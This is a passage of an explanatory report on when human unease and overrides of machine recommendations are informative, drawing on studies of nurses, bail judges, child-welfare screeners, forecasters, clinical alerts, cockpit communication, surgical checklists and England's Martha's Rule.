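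A nurse who gives insulin meets both conditions fairly well. Food, illness and insulin affect blood sugar in ways she can learn, and the next reading arrives within hours. She has less chance to learn to recognise the adviser's mistakes. If one recommended dose in twenty is wrong, and she changes the ones she doubts, she never finds out what the original doses would have done. A software update could also change which patients the adviser gets wrong, and her old instincts about it might then mislead her.

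### From a patient to a recommendation

The clinical studies measured unease about a patient, but the relevant unease for an AI adviser is about its recommendation. A dose of twelve units can be right for a patient who is deteriorating, or wrong for one who looks well.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are deteriorating, and the adviser's dose is wrong for 40% of them and for about 4% of the rest, or 5% overall. Nurses feel uneasy about 36% of the deteriorating patients and 2% of the others. That is a likelihood ratio of 18 for deterioration, about the same as the Mayo nurses achieved. Suppose also that their unease depends only on how the patient is doing and not on the dose:

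| | Dose wrong | Dose right |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse uneasy, patient deteriorating | 29 | 43 |
| Nurse uneasy, patient stable | 8 | 188 |
| Nurse not uneasy | 463 | 9,269 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

The nurses are uneasy in 37 of the 500 cases with a wrong dose (7.4%) and 231 of the 9,500 with a right one (2.4%). They are therefore only about three times as likely to be uneasy when the dose is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The ratios were also low in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, where physicians reacted directly to a machine's recommendations.

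Worry can also change what happens to the patient. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses whose worry rose to 3 or 4 during a shift nearly always called a doctor or another senior clinician, who could then arrange a move to intensive care. In Melbourne, a carer's "yes" could set off the hospital's procedures for a deteriorating child. Some patients may therefore have gone into intensive care partly because someone was worried about them, which would make the worry look more accurate than it was.

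Kahneman and Klein retell an extreme case of this, about an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

Worry can also look less accurate than it was if it leads to treatment that prevents the harm. An early warning system called CONCERN treats more frequent checks by nurses as a sign of concern and turns them into an hourly risk score for the whole care team, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. In a trial described in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, patients whose teams had the system were 35.6% less likely to die than patients with usual care, but 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive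 care. A researcher who counted intensive care as the bad outcome would conclude that these patients did worse, even though the extra transfers may have helped keep them alive.

The same scoring problem would arise with an insulin adviser. If it recommends twelve units, but an uneasy nurse gives eight and her patient's blood sugar is fine at bedtime, the record shows a good result for eight but not whether twelve would have harmed him.

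## Do people who override machine advice decide better?

If a judge detains a man whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial, just as nobody learns what twelve units would have done when a nurse gives eight instead. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) estimates these missing outcomes for bail decisions and uses them to compare judges' overrides with the advice they rejected.

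### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, the judges had to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) low. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

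A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate this preference from her skill at predicting misconduct, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with the misconduct they expected among the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

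Some of that lowest-scoring 80% had been in jail, so their behaviour on release was unknown. The researchers got round this by using the court's shift system, which matched judges with cases almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released many more than others. For any group of defendants, such as everyone the algorithm recommended for release, the estimate went like this:

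1. For each judge, work out what share of the group she released, and what share of those people then committed misconduct.
2. Plot the judges as 62 points and fit a straight line through them.
3. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released the whole group.

The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the people the algorithm recommended for release and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating the steps with other risk cut-offs gave the misconduct rate expected under the algorithm at each judge's release rate. The estimates for lower-risk groups required little extrapolation, because at least one judge had usually released everyone in them.

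After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. Taken at face value, this means the judges detained people who were safer than the ones they released.

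The 90% is a share of judges, not overrides, so it doesn't mean nine in ten overrides were wrong. The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it.

The estimates for single judges were too noisy to identify that 10%. To find out what good judges did differently, the researchers studied a looser group of every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of outperforming the algorithm. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in this group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it.

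The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered helped them. The other judges did worse than their model, and would have made fewer mistakes by applying their own habits consistently.

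Judges usually decided before the hearing, so most of their extra information came from the report on their desk. The weaker judges gave more weight to a missing phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff, for example that the defendant was a threat to someone, which did predict misconduct. When weaker judges heard a case in which somebody had committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rates barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important, while the better ones rated mental health, substance abuse and money as more important.

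These differences lasted. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases averaged about 0.7 points worse in the second half. An adviser could therefore learn something from an operator's past overrides, if it had enough of them.

Research on bail elsewhere is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

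A judge may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge who releases a defendant on official advice is blamed less if the defendant commits another crime. If so, some judges agree with the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, and overriding it takes more courage than agreeing.

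Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires, and doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### When the score is wrong

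The bail algorithm worked as its designers intended, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see what people do when the machine malfunctions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The riskiest cases also carried a flag, and a worker who wanted to drop a flagged case needed a supervisor's approval. Unknown to the workers, some database queries were returning zeros by mistake, so the score they saw was sometimes too low or too high.

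De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest, so they were not relying on the displayed score alone. The outcomes also supported their choices, because after investigators visited the families, the county offered services in more than half of the cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

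The workers were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that should not have been flagged. So they overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

The same researchers reworked the data in a later paper with the same short title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova). They found that the fault had not occurred at random. The evidence that workers caught scores that were too low still held, but the results for wrong flags suggested automation bias. Workers seemed to investigate some cases because of the flag, and those investigations led to services less often than similar ones did. This evidence is weak because only 41 cases in the data had a wrong flag.

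The workers had advantages that the bail judges lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had done the job before the tool existed. The tool gave a score with no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say whether an explanation would have helped. It might have exposed the zeros, or it might have convinced workers that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

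The workers' discretion affected fairness as well as accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the county would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to 9.

### Large changes and small ones

A judge or a hotline worker can only accept or reject a recommendation, but a nurse can change a recommended dose of twelve units to eleven or to four. Companies that forecast their own sales make similar adjustments all the time. Software predicts demand for each product, and staff raise or lower the figure.

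*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward changes to a forecast were much less likely than downward ones to improve it, and were more often in the wrong direction. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail, from over 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts, on average. At the three companies that weren't retailers, this reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward changes there went the wrong way, for example raising a forecast of 600 units to 650 when sales turned out to be 580. If these companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

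Large changes to forecasts tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage. A forecaster who makes one will have to explain it to senior managers if it goes wrong, so she probably knows something definite, such as the date of a promotion. Many of the small changes looked like tweaks by people who wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that staff changed more forecasts early in a review meeting than later, when they were tired and felt they had done enough.

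The same reasoning suggests that an insulin adviser should give more weight to a nurse's cut from twelve units to four than to a cut from twelve to eleven. The direction of the change may matter too. Nurses are unlikely to share a sales team's optimism, and omission bias would more likely make them lean towards low doses. If so, an increase would be more informative than a cut.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is a larger number than the likely sales the software was predicting, so the errors don't necessarily reflect poor judgment. A nurse who gives eight units because the patient is about to go for a scan and may miss his supper could be scored as equally inaccurate if the advisory system compared her dose with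 his usual needs.

### Hospital alerts

Clinicians override most of the pop-up alerts in hospital record systems. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) puts the share they don't accept at about 90%. If clinicians override sound alerts at that rate, an override alone is almost worthless as evidence that the alert was wrong, because its likelihood ratio can't be higher than about 1.1.

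Many of these overrides are also delays rather than refusals. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient.

Some systems also let clinicians type a comment when they override. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, nobody was acting on these comments until a student researcher happened to notice how angry some of them were. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated all 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken because the alert had appeared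 at least once contrary to the rule's logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. The remaining 45 were sound.

One alert told doctors that a patient with heart disease should be on a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. One doctor wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database filed it under a separate heading that the rule didn't include. Another alert warned of low or missing potassium results in patients who took the heart drug digoxin. It went off whenever the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled sample. After the hospital fixed the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

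Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones at the top. The simplest used the number of comments per alert, because a raw count would favour the rules that produced the most alerts. The second used the share of a rule's comments that contained irritated words or punctuation from a list the team had drawn up. The third used a simple program that learned from hand-labelled examples which comments were worth investigating.

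| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance of placing a faulty rule above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 50% |
| Comments per alert | 8 | 49% |
| Irritated wording | 16 | 72% |
| Trained program | 17 | 74% |

The rate of comments was no better than chance at identifying faulty alerts overall, and worse than chance in the top 20. Clinicians evidently comment on sound alerts for many reasons, so the content of their comments was more useful than the rate. The trained program did slightly better than the word list but took much more work, so the hospital chose the list. Its alert team now receives a daily email of all the comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

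Aaron and colleagues found the faults by following up complaints, so they could have counted a broken rule as sound if nobody complained about it. The rankings may have succeeded partly by predicting which rules would be examined closely. Since one misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, the figure of 62 doesn't mean that most overrides of those rules were correct.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could summarise the comments clinicians type when they override alerts. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had typed 85,886 of these comments in a year. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a sample of 3,919 comments about eight alerts, and asked two physicians to summarise the same comments. Five specialists, who didn't know which summaries were GPT-4's, rated them as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5, against 2.7) and about equal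 in clarity and accuracy. They found nothing made up in GPT-4's summaries. The researchers didn't check whether the summaries led anyone to repair an alert.

Comments can't help explain overrides if clinicians don't write them. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found typed text in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". The most common menu option was "physician approved override", which gives no reason for the override.

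A hospital can look for sudden changes in the number of overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) charted about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The team showed the charts to a panel of more than thirty experts, who could usually explain a high override rate. For instance, several of the most overridden alerts existed to satisfy regulators.

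One alert warned that a patient was under the wrong infection precautions. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023, and the panel couldn't explain why. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with people on the wards revealed that the hospital had just ended universal masking, and that the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought policing infection control wasn't their job. The overrides pointed to a real problem with who received the alert, and the team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff.

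### Stanislav Petrov and the missile warning

The best-known override of a machine took place in a bunker south of Moscow on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also had doubts about the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rockets.

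Petrov's story, like a doctor's case report on one patient, shows that something can happen but not how often. A person with knowledge from outside the system can be right when the system is wrong. But the story became famous because of how it turned out, so it can't be used to estimate how often people are right when they override a warning. With enough warnings and enough officers, a story like it would surface whether 90% of overrides were correct or 10%.

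His success is also weak evidence of skill. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time.

In other famous cases, the person who discounted the equipment was wrong. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant who took the call, knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler had information that the equipment lacked and a sensible reason for discounting what it showed.

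### Judging a single override

In the field studies, the value of an override depended on who made it, what information they had that the machine lacked, and whether they gave a reason. An AI system advising a particular nurse can't use all of these factors equally well.

A nurse's track record is the slowest evidence to become useful. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, too few to grade most of them individually. If 5% of an insulin adviser's doses are wrong, a nurse who handles 600 doses will see about 30 wrong ones. If she overrides 18 of those, her true rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The hospital would also first have to work out which doses were wrong.

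It is easier to find out what information the operator has. An adviser could ask whether she has been at the bedside in the last hour or is working from the same chart it has. The hotline workers did well with information that was missing from the score. The weaker judges also had extra information, but much of it distracted them, so access alone isn't enough.

A reason can be useful immediately, even from a nurse the adviser has never dealt with, if it contains a fact that can be checked. "He's on carvedilol" takes seconds to confirm. Fildes and Goodwin warn that forecasters could invent an explanation for every random change in sales, and they advise companies to record the reason for each forecast change so that staff can later review which reasons were good. In their survey, 69% of companies said they did this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

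Making the reason compulsory would be a mistake, though. A nurse in a hurry can type "CCCC" to get past a required box, and one who is uneasy but can't yet say why might give the twelve units because she has nothing to write in the box.

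## Do pauses, challenges and checklists turn unease into better decisions?

A nurse who is uneasy but has nothing to type in the box needs another way to act on her doubt. Airlines have worked on this problem since the late 1970s, because accident investigators kept hearing cockpit recordings in which a junior pilot hinted that something was wrong and the captain carried on. Hospitals later adopted the airlines' remedies and added some of their own.

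### The hints on Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, hit a bridge less than a mile from the runway and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people on the bridge. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blames the crew for leaving the engines' anti-ice system off and taking off with snow on the wings. It also blames the captain for not abandoning the take-off when the first officer pointed out odd instrument readings.

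Ice had blocked the pressure probes in the engine inlets, so the gauges that pilots use to set take-off power showed the target of 2.04 when the true value was 1.70. The engines were producing much less thrust than the crew thought.

The first officer was flying, but only the captain could decide to abandon the take-off. As the engines sped up, the first officer said that something didn't seem right. A few seconds later he said, "that's not right," and the captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty." He was reading out the airspeed, 80 knots, which didn't settle a doubt about the engines. The first officer again said he didn't think it was right, then about nine seconds later said, "maybe it is," and then, "I don't know." After the first officer's first remark, the captain had roughly half a minute to call off the take-off.

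The first officer was uneasy, but he never said which reading bothered him, or said "stop". Several people who knew him told investigators that he wouldn't hesitate to speak up if he knew something specific was wrong. On this take-off he apparently didn't know anything specific. The two men had flown together for only 17½ hours, and a controller had just asked them not to delay because another aircraft was about to land.

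### How junior pilots phrase a doubt

Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, measured "mitigation", the linguistic term for softening a remark, in cockpit transcripts. Subordinates softened their speech more than captains did, and captains were less likely to take up softened suggestions. Crews spoke more directly once they knew they had a problem or an emergency, but a warning is most useful before everyone agrees that something is wrong.

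Accident transcripts are a biased sample, because a flight on which the captain took the hint usually lands safely and nobody transcribes the recording. In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu avoided this problem by describing flight situations to pilots and asking what they would say to get a colleague to correct a mistake. Captains mostly chose commands, while first officers mostly chose hints. On a ward, a nurse who doubts a dose that a doctor is about to give has a similar range of options:

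| Form | What the nurse might say |
|---|---|
| Command | "Stop. Don't give that." |
| Shared duty | "We need to recheck his sugar before this goes in." |
| Preference | "I'd rather wait for the next reading." |
| Question | "Has he eaten?" |
| Hint | "Twelve's quite a lot." |

Fischer and Orasanu had captains and first officers rate remarks like these. Both groups preferred remarks that appealed to the crew's shared responsibility over commands, and they rated requests more highly when a reason came with them. These ratings were pilots' opinions, not results from real flights, but they suggest that a junior pilot has options besides hinting and giving orders to a superior.

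An AI adviser that takes a hedged question literally can repeat the captain's mistake. If the nurse asks, "Is twelve right for him?" and the adviser replies that twelve fits his last three readings, the answer may, like "there's eighty," be accurate but irrelevant to what is bothering her.

### What the listener has to do

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a fault in the landing gear. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but hadn't insisted, and ten people died. NASA held a workshop on such failures the following year, and airlines began to teach crew resource management (CRM), which trains captains to ask for doubts and junior crew to state them clearly. One common version gives the doubter five steps:

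1. Get the captain's attention.
2. Say that you are concerned.
3. Describe the problem as you see it.
4. Propose what to do about it.
5. Ask whether the captain agrees.

The last step matters because it forces a reply. The third step is hard for someone who is only uneasy, but even "the engines don't sound right for this power setting" would have given the captain of Flight 90 something to check.

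The two-challenge rule adds a consequence for not replying. If the pilot who is flying strays from a safe path and gives no sensible answer to two challenges, the other pilot assumes the first is incapacitated and takes the controls. Airlines use the rule partly for cases where a pilot has become incapacitated, for example by a stroke, and nobody has noticed.

Hospitals use a milder version. TeamSTEPPS, a training programme that two US government agencies released in 2006, tells staff to voice a concern at least twice if the first attempt gets no proper response. The person being challenged must acknowledge the concern. If the result still isn't acceptable, staff go to a supervisor or someone else with the authority to step in.

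The same programme teaches three increasingly strong phrases, known as CUS for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". A nurse begins with "I'm concerned about this dose." If that fails, she says, "I'm uncomfortable with it," and then, "This is a safety issue." The whole team learns these phrases, so a doctor who hears the third is supposed to stop and resolve the problem before continuing. The second phrase suits unease particularly well, because a nurse can be uncomfortable without knowing why.

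| Procedure | What the doubter does | What the listener must do |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | States the problem, proposes an action and asks for agreement | Ask for doubts and answer them |
| Two-challenge rule in a cockpit | Challenges twice, then takes the controls | Give a sensible answer or lose control of the aircraft |
| Two-challenge rule in a hospital | Voices the concern twice, then goes over the listener's head | Acknowledge the concern |
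| CUS | Moves from "concerned" to "uncomfortable" to "safety" | Stop at "safety" until the team has dealt with it |

None of these procedures guarantees that the listener will consider the doubt. The first officer of Flight 90 challenged the captain twice, and the captain replied once. A captain who says "yes it is" without looking at the gauge has arguably complied with the two-challenge rule as written, so a useful version has to require the captain to address the doubt itself.

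### Does training people to speak up work?

Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training and found large effects on crews' attitudes and behaviour. The evidence that it prevents crashes is less clear, because crashes are rare and airlines were also reducing them in other ways. Its most famous success is United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic controls in 1989. The captain accepted help from an off-duty instructor, who worked the throttles, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain credited CRM, but like Petrov's override, this is a single case that people remember because of how it ended.

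Hospitals have run more controlled tests, with mixed results. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists between two simulated operations. In the second, they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively, but this design can't fully separate the effect of the teaching from that of practice. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a simulated case before or after a workshop on speaking up. The workshop did not significantly change how many spoke up.

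Changing the senior person's behaviour may work better than training the junior one. In a trial that Maria Salazar and colleagues published in 2014, 55 medical students assisted a surgeon on a simulator. The surgeon either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so, and later made a scripted mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The effect of encouragement alone was probably smaller, since the comparison group had been discouraged. The students also had little to lose by speaking up in a simulation.

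The best evidence about real patients comes from US veterans' hospitals. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 74 hospitals whose surgical teams had been trained to challenge each other and hold briefings, and compared them with 34 hospitals still waiting for the training. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained group and 7% in the other. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the trained group began with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. The programme also included checklists, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from speaking up.

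### Two verdicts on the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and takes a couple of minutes. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are facts to confirm, such as the patient's identity and whether he has had antibiotics. But before the first cut, everyone also gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns. A nurse with a doubt can therefore raise it when her turn comes, without having to interrupt anyone.

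Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison after the government of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Their study covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations.

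| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study, which covered eight hospitals. In Ontario, both changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the study had enough patients to detect a large benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which excludes a reduction close to the one in the first study.

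The results may differ partly because the eight hospitals had more room to improve. Their teams completed all six tracked safety steps in only 34% of operations before the checklist was introduced, and in 57% afterwards. Ontario's hospitals probably completed such steps more reliably to begin with.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and its death rates were based on about 56 deaths before the checklist was introduced and 32 after. Staff knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful in ways that had little to do with the checklist.

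The most important explanation here is that the Ontario teams may not have really used the checklist. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist to their colleagues. In Ontario it was introduced as a policy. Hospitals there reported near-universal use, but a hospital can report that a form is complete without knowing whether anyone discussed its items. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed 100% completion. The teams completed an average of four of the 13 items, and no team completed all of them.

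The same problem occurred on Flight 90. While the aircraft stood in the snow, the first officer read "anti-ice" from a checklist and the captain answered "off". The NTSB found no sign that either man considered turning the anti-ice system on, although doing so would probably have prevented the crash.

Later research supports the idea that real use matters, but not conclusively. Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that after a Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were less than half as high as before when teams completed it, but there was no clear benefit when they completed only part of it. However, teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already at greater risk. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, randomizing the order in which surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications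 fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, but the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

So the checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, but by less than the first study suggested. None of these studies separates the effect of the nurse's turn to speak from the effect of the antibiotics.

### Slowing down at the right moment

A checklist stops the team at fixed points, but problems can also arise between them. Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto, studied how expert surgeons slow down from routine to more careful work during an operation. She and her colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons and watched others operate. Some slowdowns were planned because the surgeon had seen on scans that a step would be difficult. The rest were responses to something unexpected, such as bleeding or tissue that didn't look right.

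Some surgeons slowed down by stopping completely. Others turned the music off, or stopped chatting while they kept operating. Moulton describes a surgeon who fails to make the switch as "drifting". Her studies show how good surgeons say they work, but don't compare patients' results when surgeons slowed down with results when they did not.

Tests of medical diagnosis suggest that slowing down does little by itself to improve accuracy. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) gave about 200 trainee doctors the same written cases, telling one group to be quick and the other to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45% right.

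A more structured pause can do better. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2010) found that a similar-looking case seen shortly before could mislead trainees. When the trainees went back over each diagnosis and listed the findings that supported it, the findings that contradicted it, and the findings they would expect but couldn't see, they regained some of the lost accuracy. The experiment had only 36 participants, and the researchers had set up the cases to mislead them.

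Matthew Sibbald and colleagues (2013) asked trainees to diagnose a heart problem by examining a simulator, then check their answer against a checklist. Accuracy improved only among those who could examine the simulator again. The others had the same list and the same time to think, but couldn't collect new facts. Likewise, a pause is most useful to the nurse with the insulin if she spends it at the bedside, since looking at "12 units" on the screen for another minute may change nothing.

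### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bike. Her family had told staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* describes the scheme that followed, which requires staff to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. If patients, relatives or staff believe the ward isn't responding to their concerns, they can call a dedicated number for an urgent review by a different team.

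The latest full figures cover September 2024 to May 2026:

| Result of the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorating, transferred or referred | 664 | 4% |
| Patient deteriorating, other change in treatment | 2,301 | 14% |
| Patient deteriorating, no change in treatment | 2,021 | 13% |
| Other clinical concern, such as late medication | 4,208 | 26% |
| Communication or discharge problem | 4,107 | 25% |
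| Anything else | 2,859 | 18% |
| Total | 16,160 | 100% |

In all, 2,965 calls about deterioration led to a change of care, which is one call in five or six. Use is still growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July and more than 19,000 in total by the end of that month.

Hospitals use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. Among calls about deterioration in the year to May 2026, 82% concerned patients whose score would not have triggered a review. Care changed in 69% of those cases. This fits the earlier evidence that a carer's worry can provide information that the chart doesn't.

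The figures don't show how many patients the calls saved. If a review team orders a scan because someone is worried, that counts as a change in treatment even if the scan finds nothing. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these patients the ward would have treated an hour later anyway. A national evaluation now under way will look at patient outcomes, workload, costs and unintended consequences, according to NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*.

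The reviewers' findings vary greatly with who calls. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls up to that month. Of the calls from staff, 60% concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of those from families and 20% of those from patients. But families called five times as often as staff, so they made most of the deterioration calls (2,814 of 4,336).

### Waiting for a call or asking first

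A telephone number helps only people who are willing to use it. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* (McKinney, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 patients, 11 relatives and 32 staff at two hospitals in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Many of the patients and relatives were afraid of overstepping if they questioned staff, and some didn't want to add to the work of a busy ward. Even a ward nurse whose relative was in hospital described being "met with a wall". All 12 patients had deteriorated seriously, but only one set of notes recorded a concern from a relative.

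McTaggart and Toscano's *Parental Escalation of Care for Kids* describes a 12-week pilot in 2025 at five hospitals in Queensland, Australia. Staff began every check of a child's vital signs by asking the parents, "Do you feel your child's condition is worse and you are now more ..." If a parent said yes, the concern went to the nurse in charge and then to the doctors, who had to keep passing it upwards until someone resolved it.

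Only 2% of parents raised a concern, and care plans changed in 63% of cases, presumably 63% of those in which a parent raised one. McTaggart and Toscano give percentages without the underlying counts, so readers can't judge their precision. Still, as in Melbourne, few parents said "yes", so asking the question seems unlikely to overwhelm a ward.

The daily question in Martha's Rule has had a similar effect in England. Between June 2025 and March 2026, it prompted 448 calls about deterioration, about a quarter of the calls in which staff had asked it. Care changed after 80% of these calls and 71% of the others. The gap is modest, and NHS England warns against using its data for such statistical comparisons, but the question evidently brought out worries worth hearing.

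### False alarms and delay

Whether a Martha's Rule call counts as a false alarm depends on what the service is for. If it is for catching acute deterioration, more than two thirds of the calls were false alarms. But about a quarter of all calls dealt with clinical problems such as a late drug or a delayed test, which most patients would be glad to have fixed.

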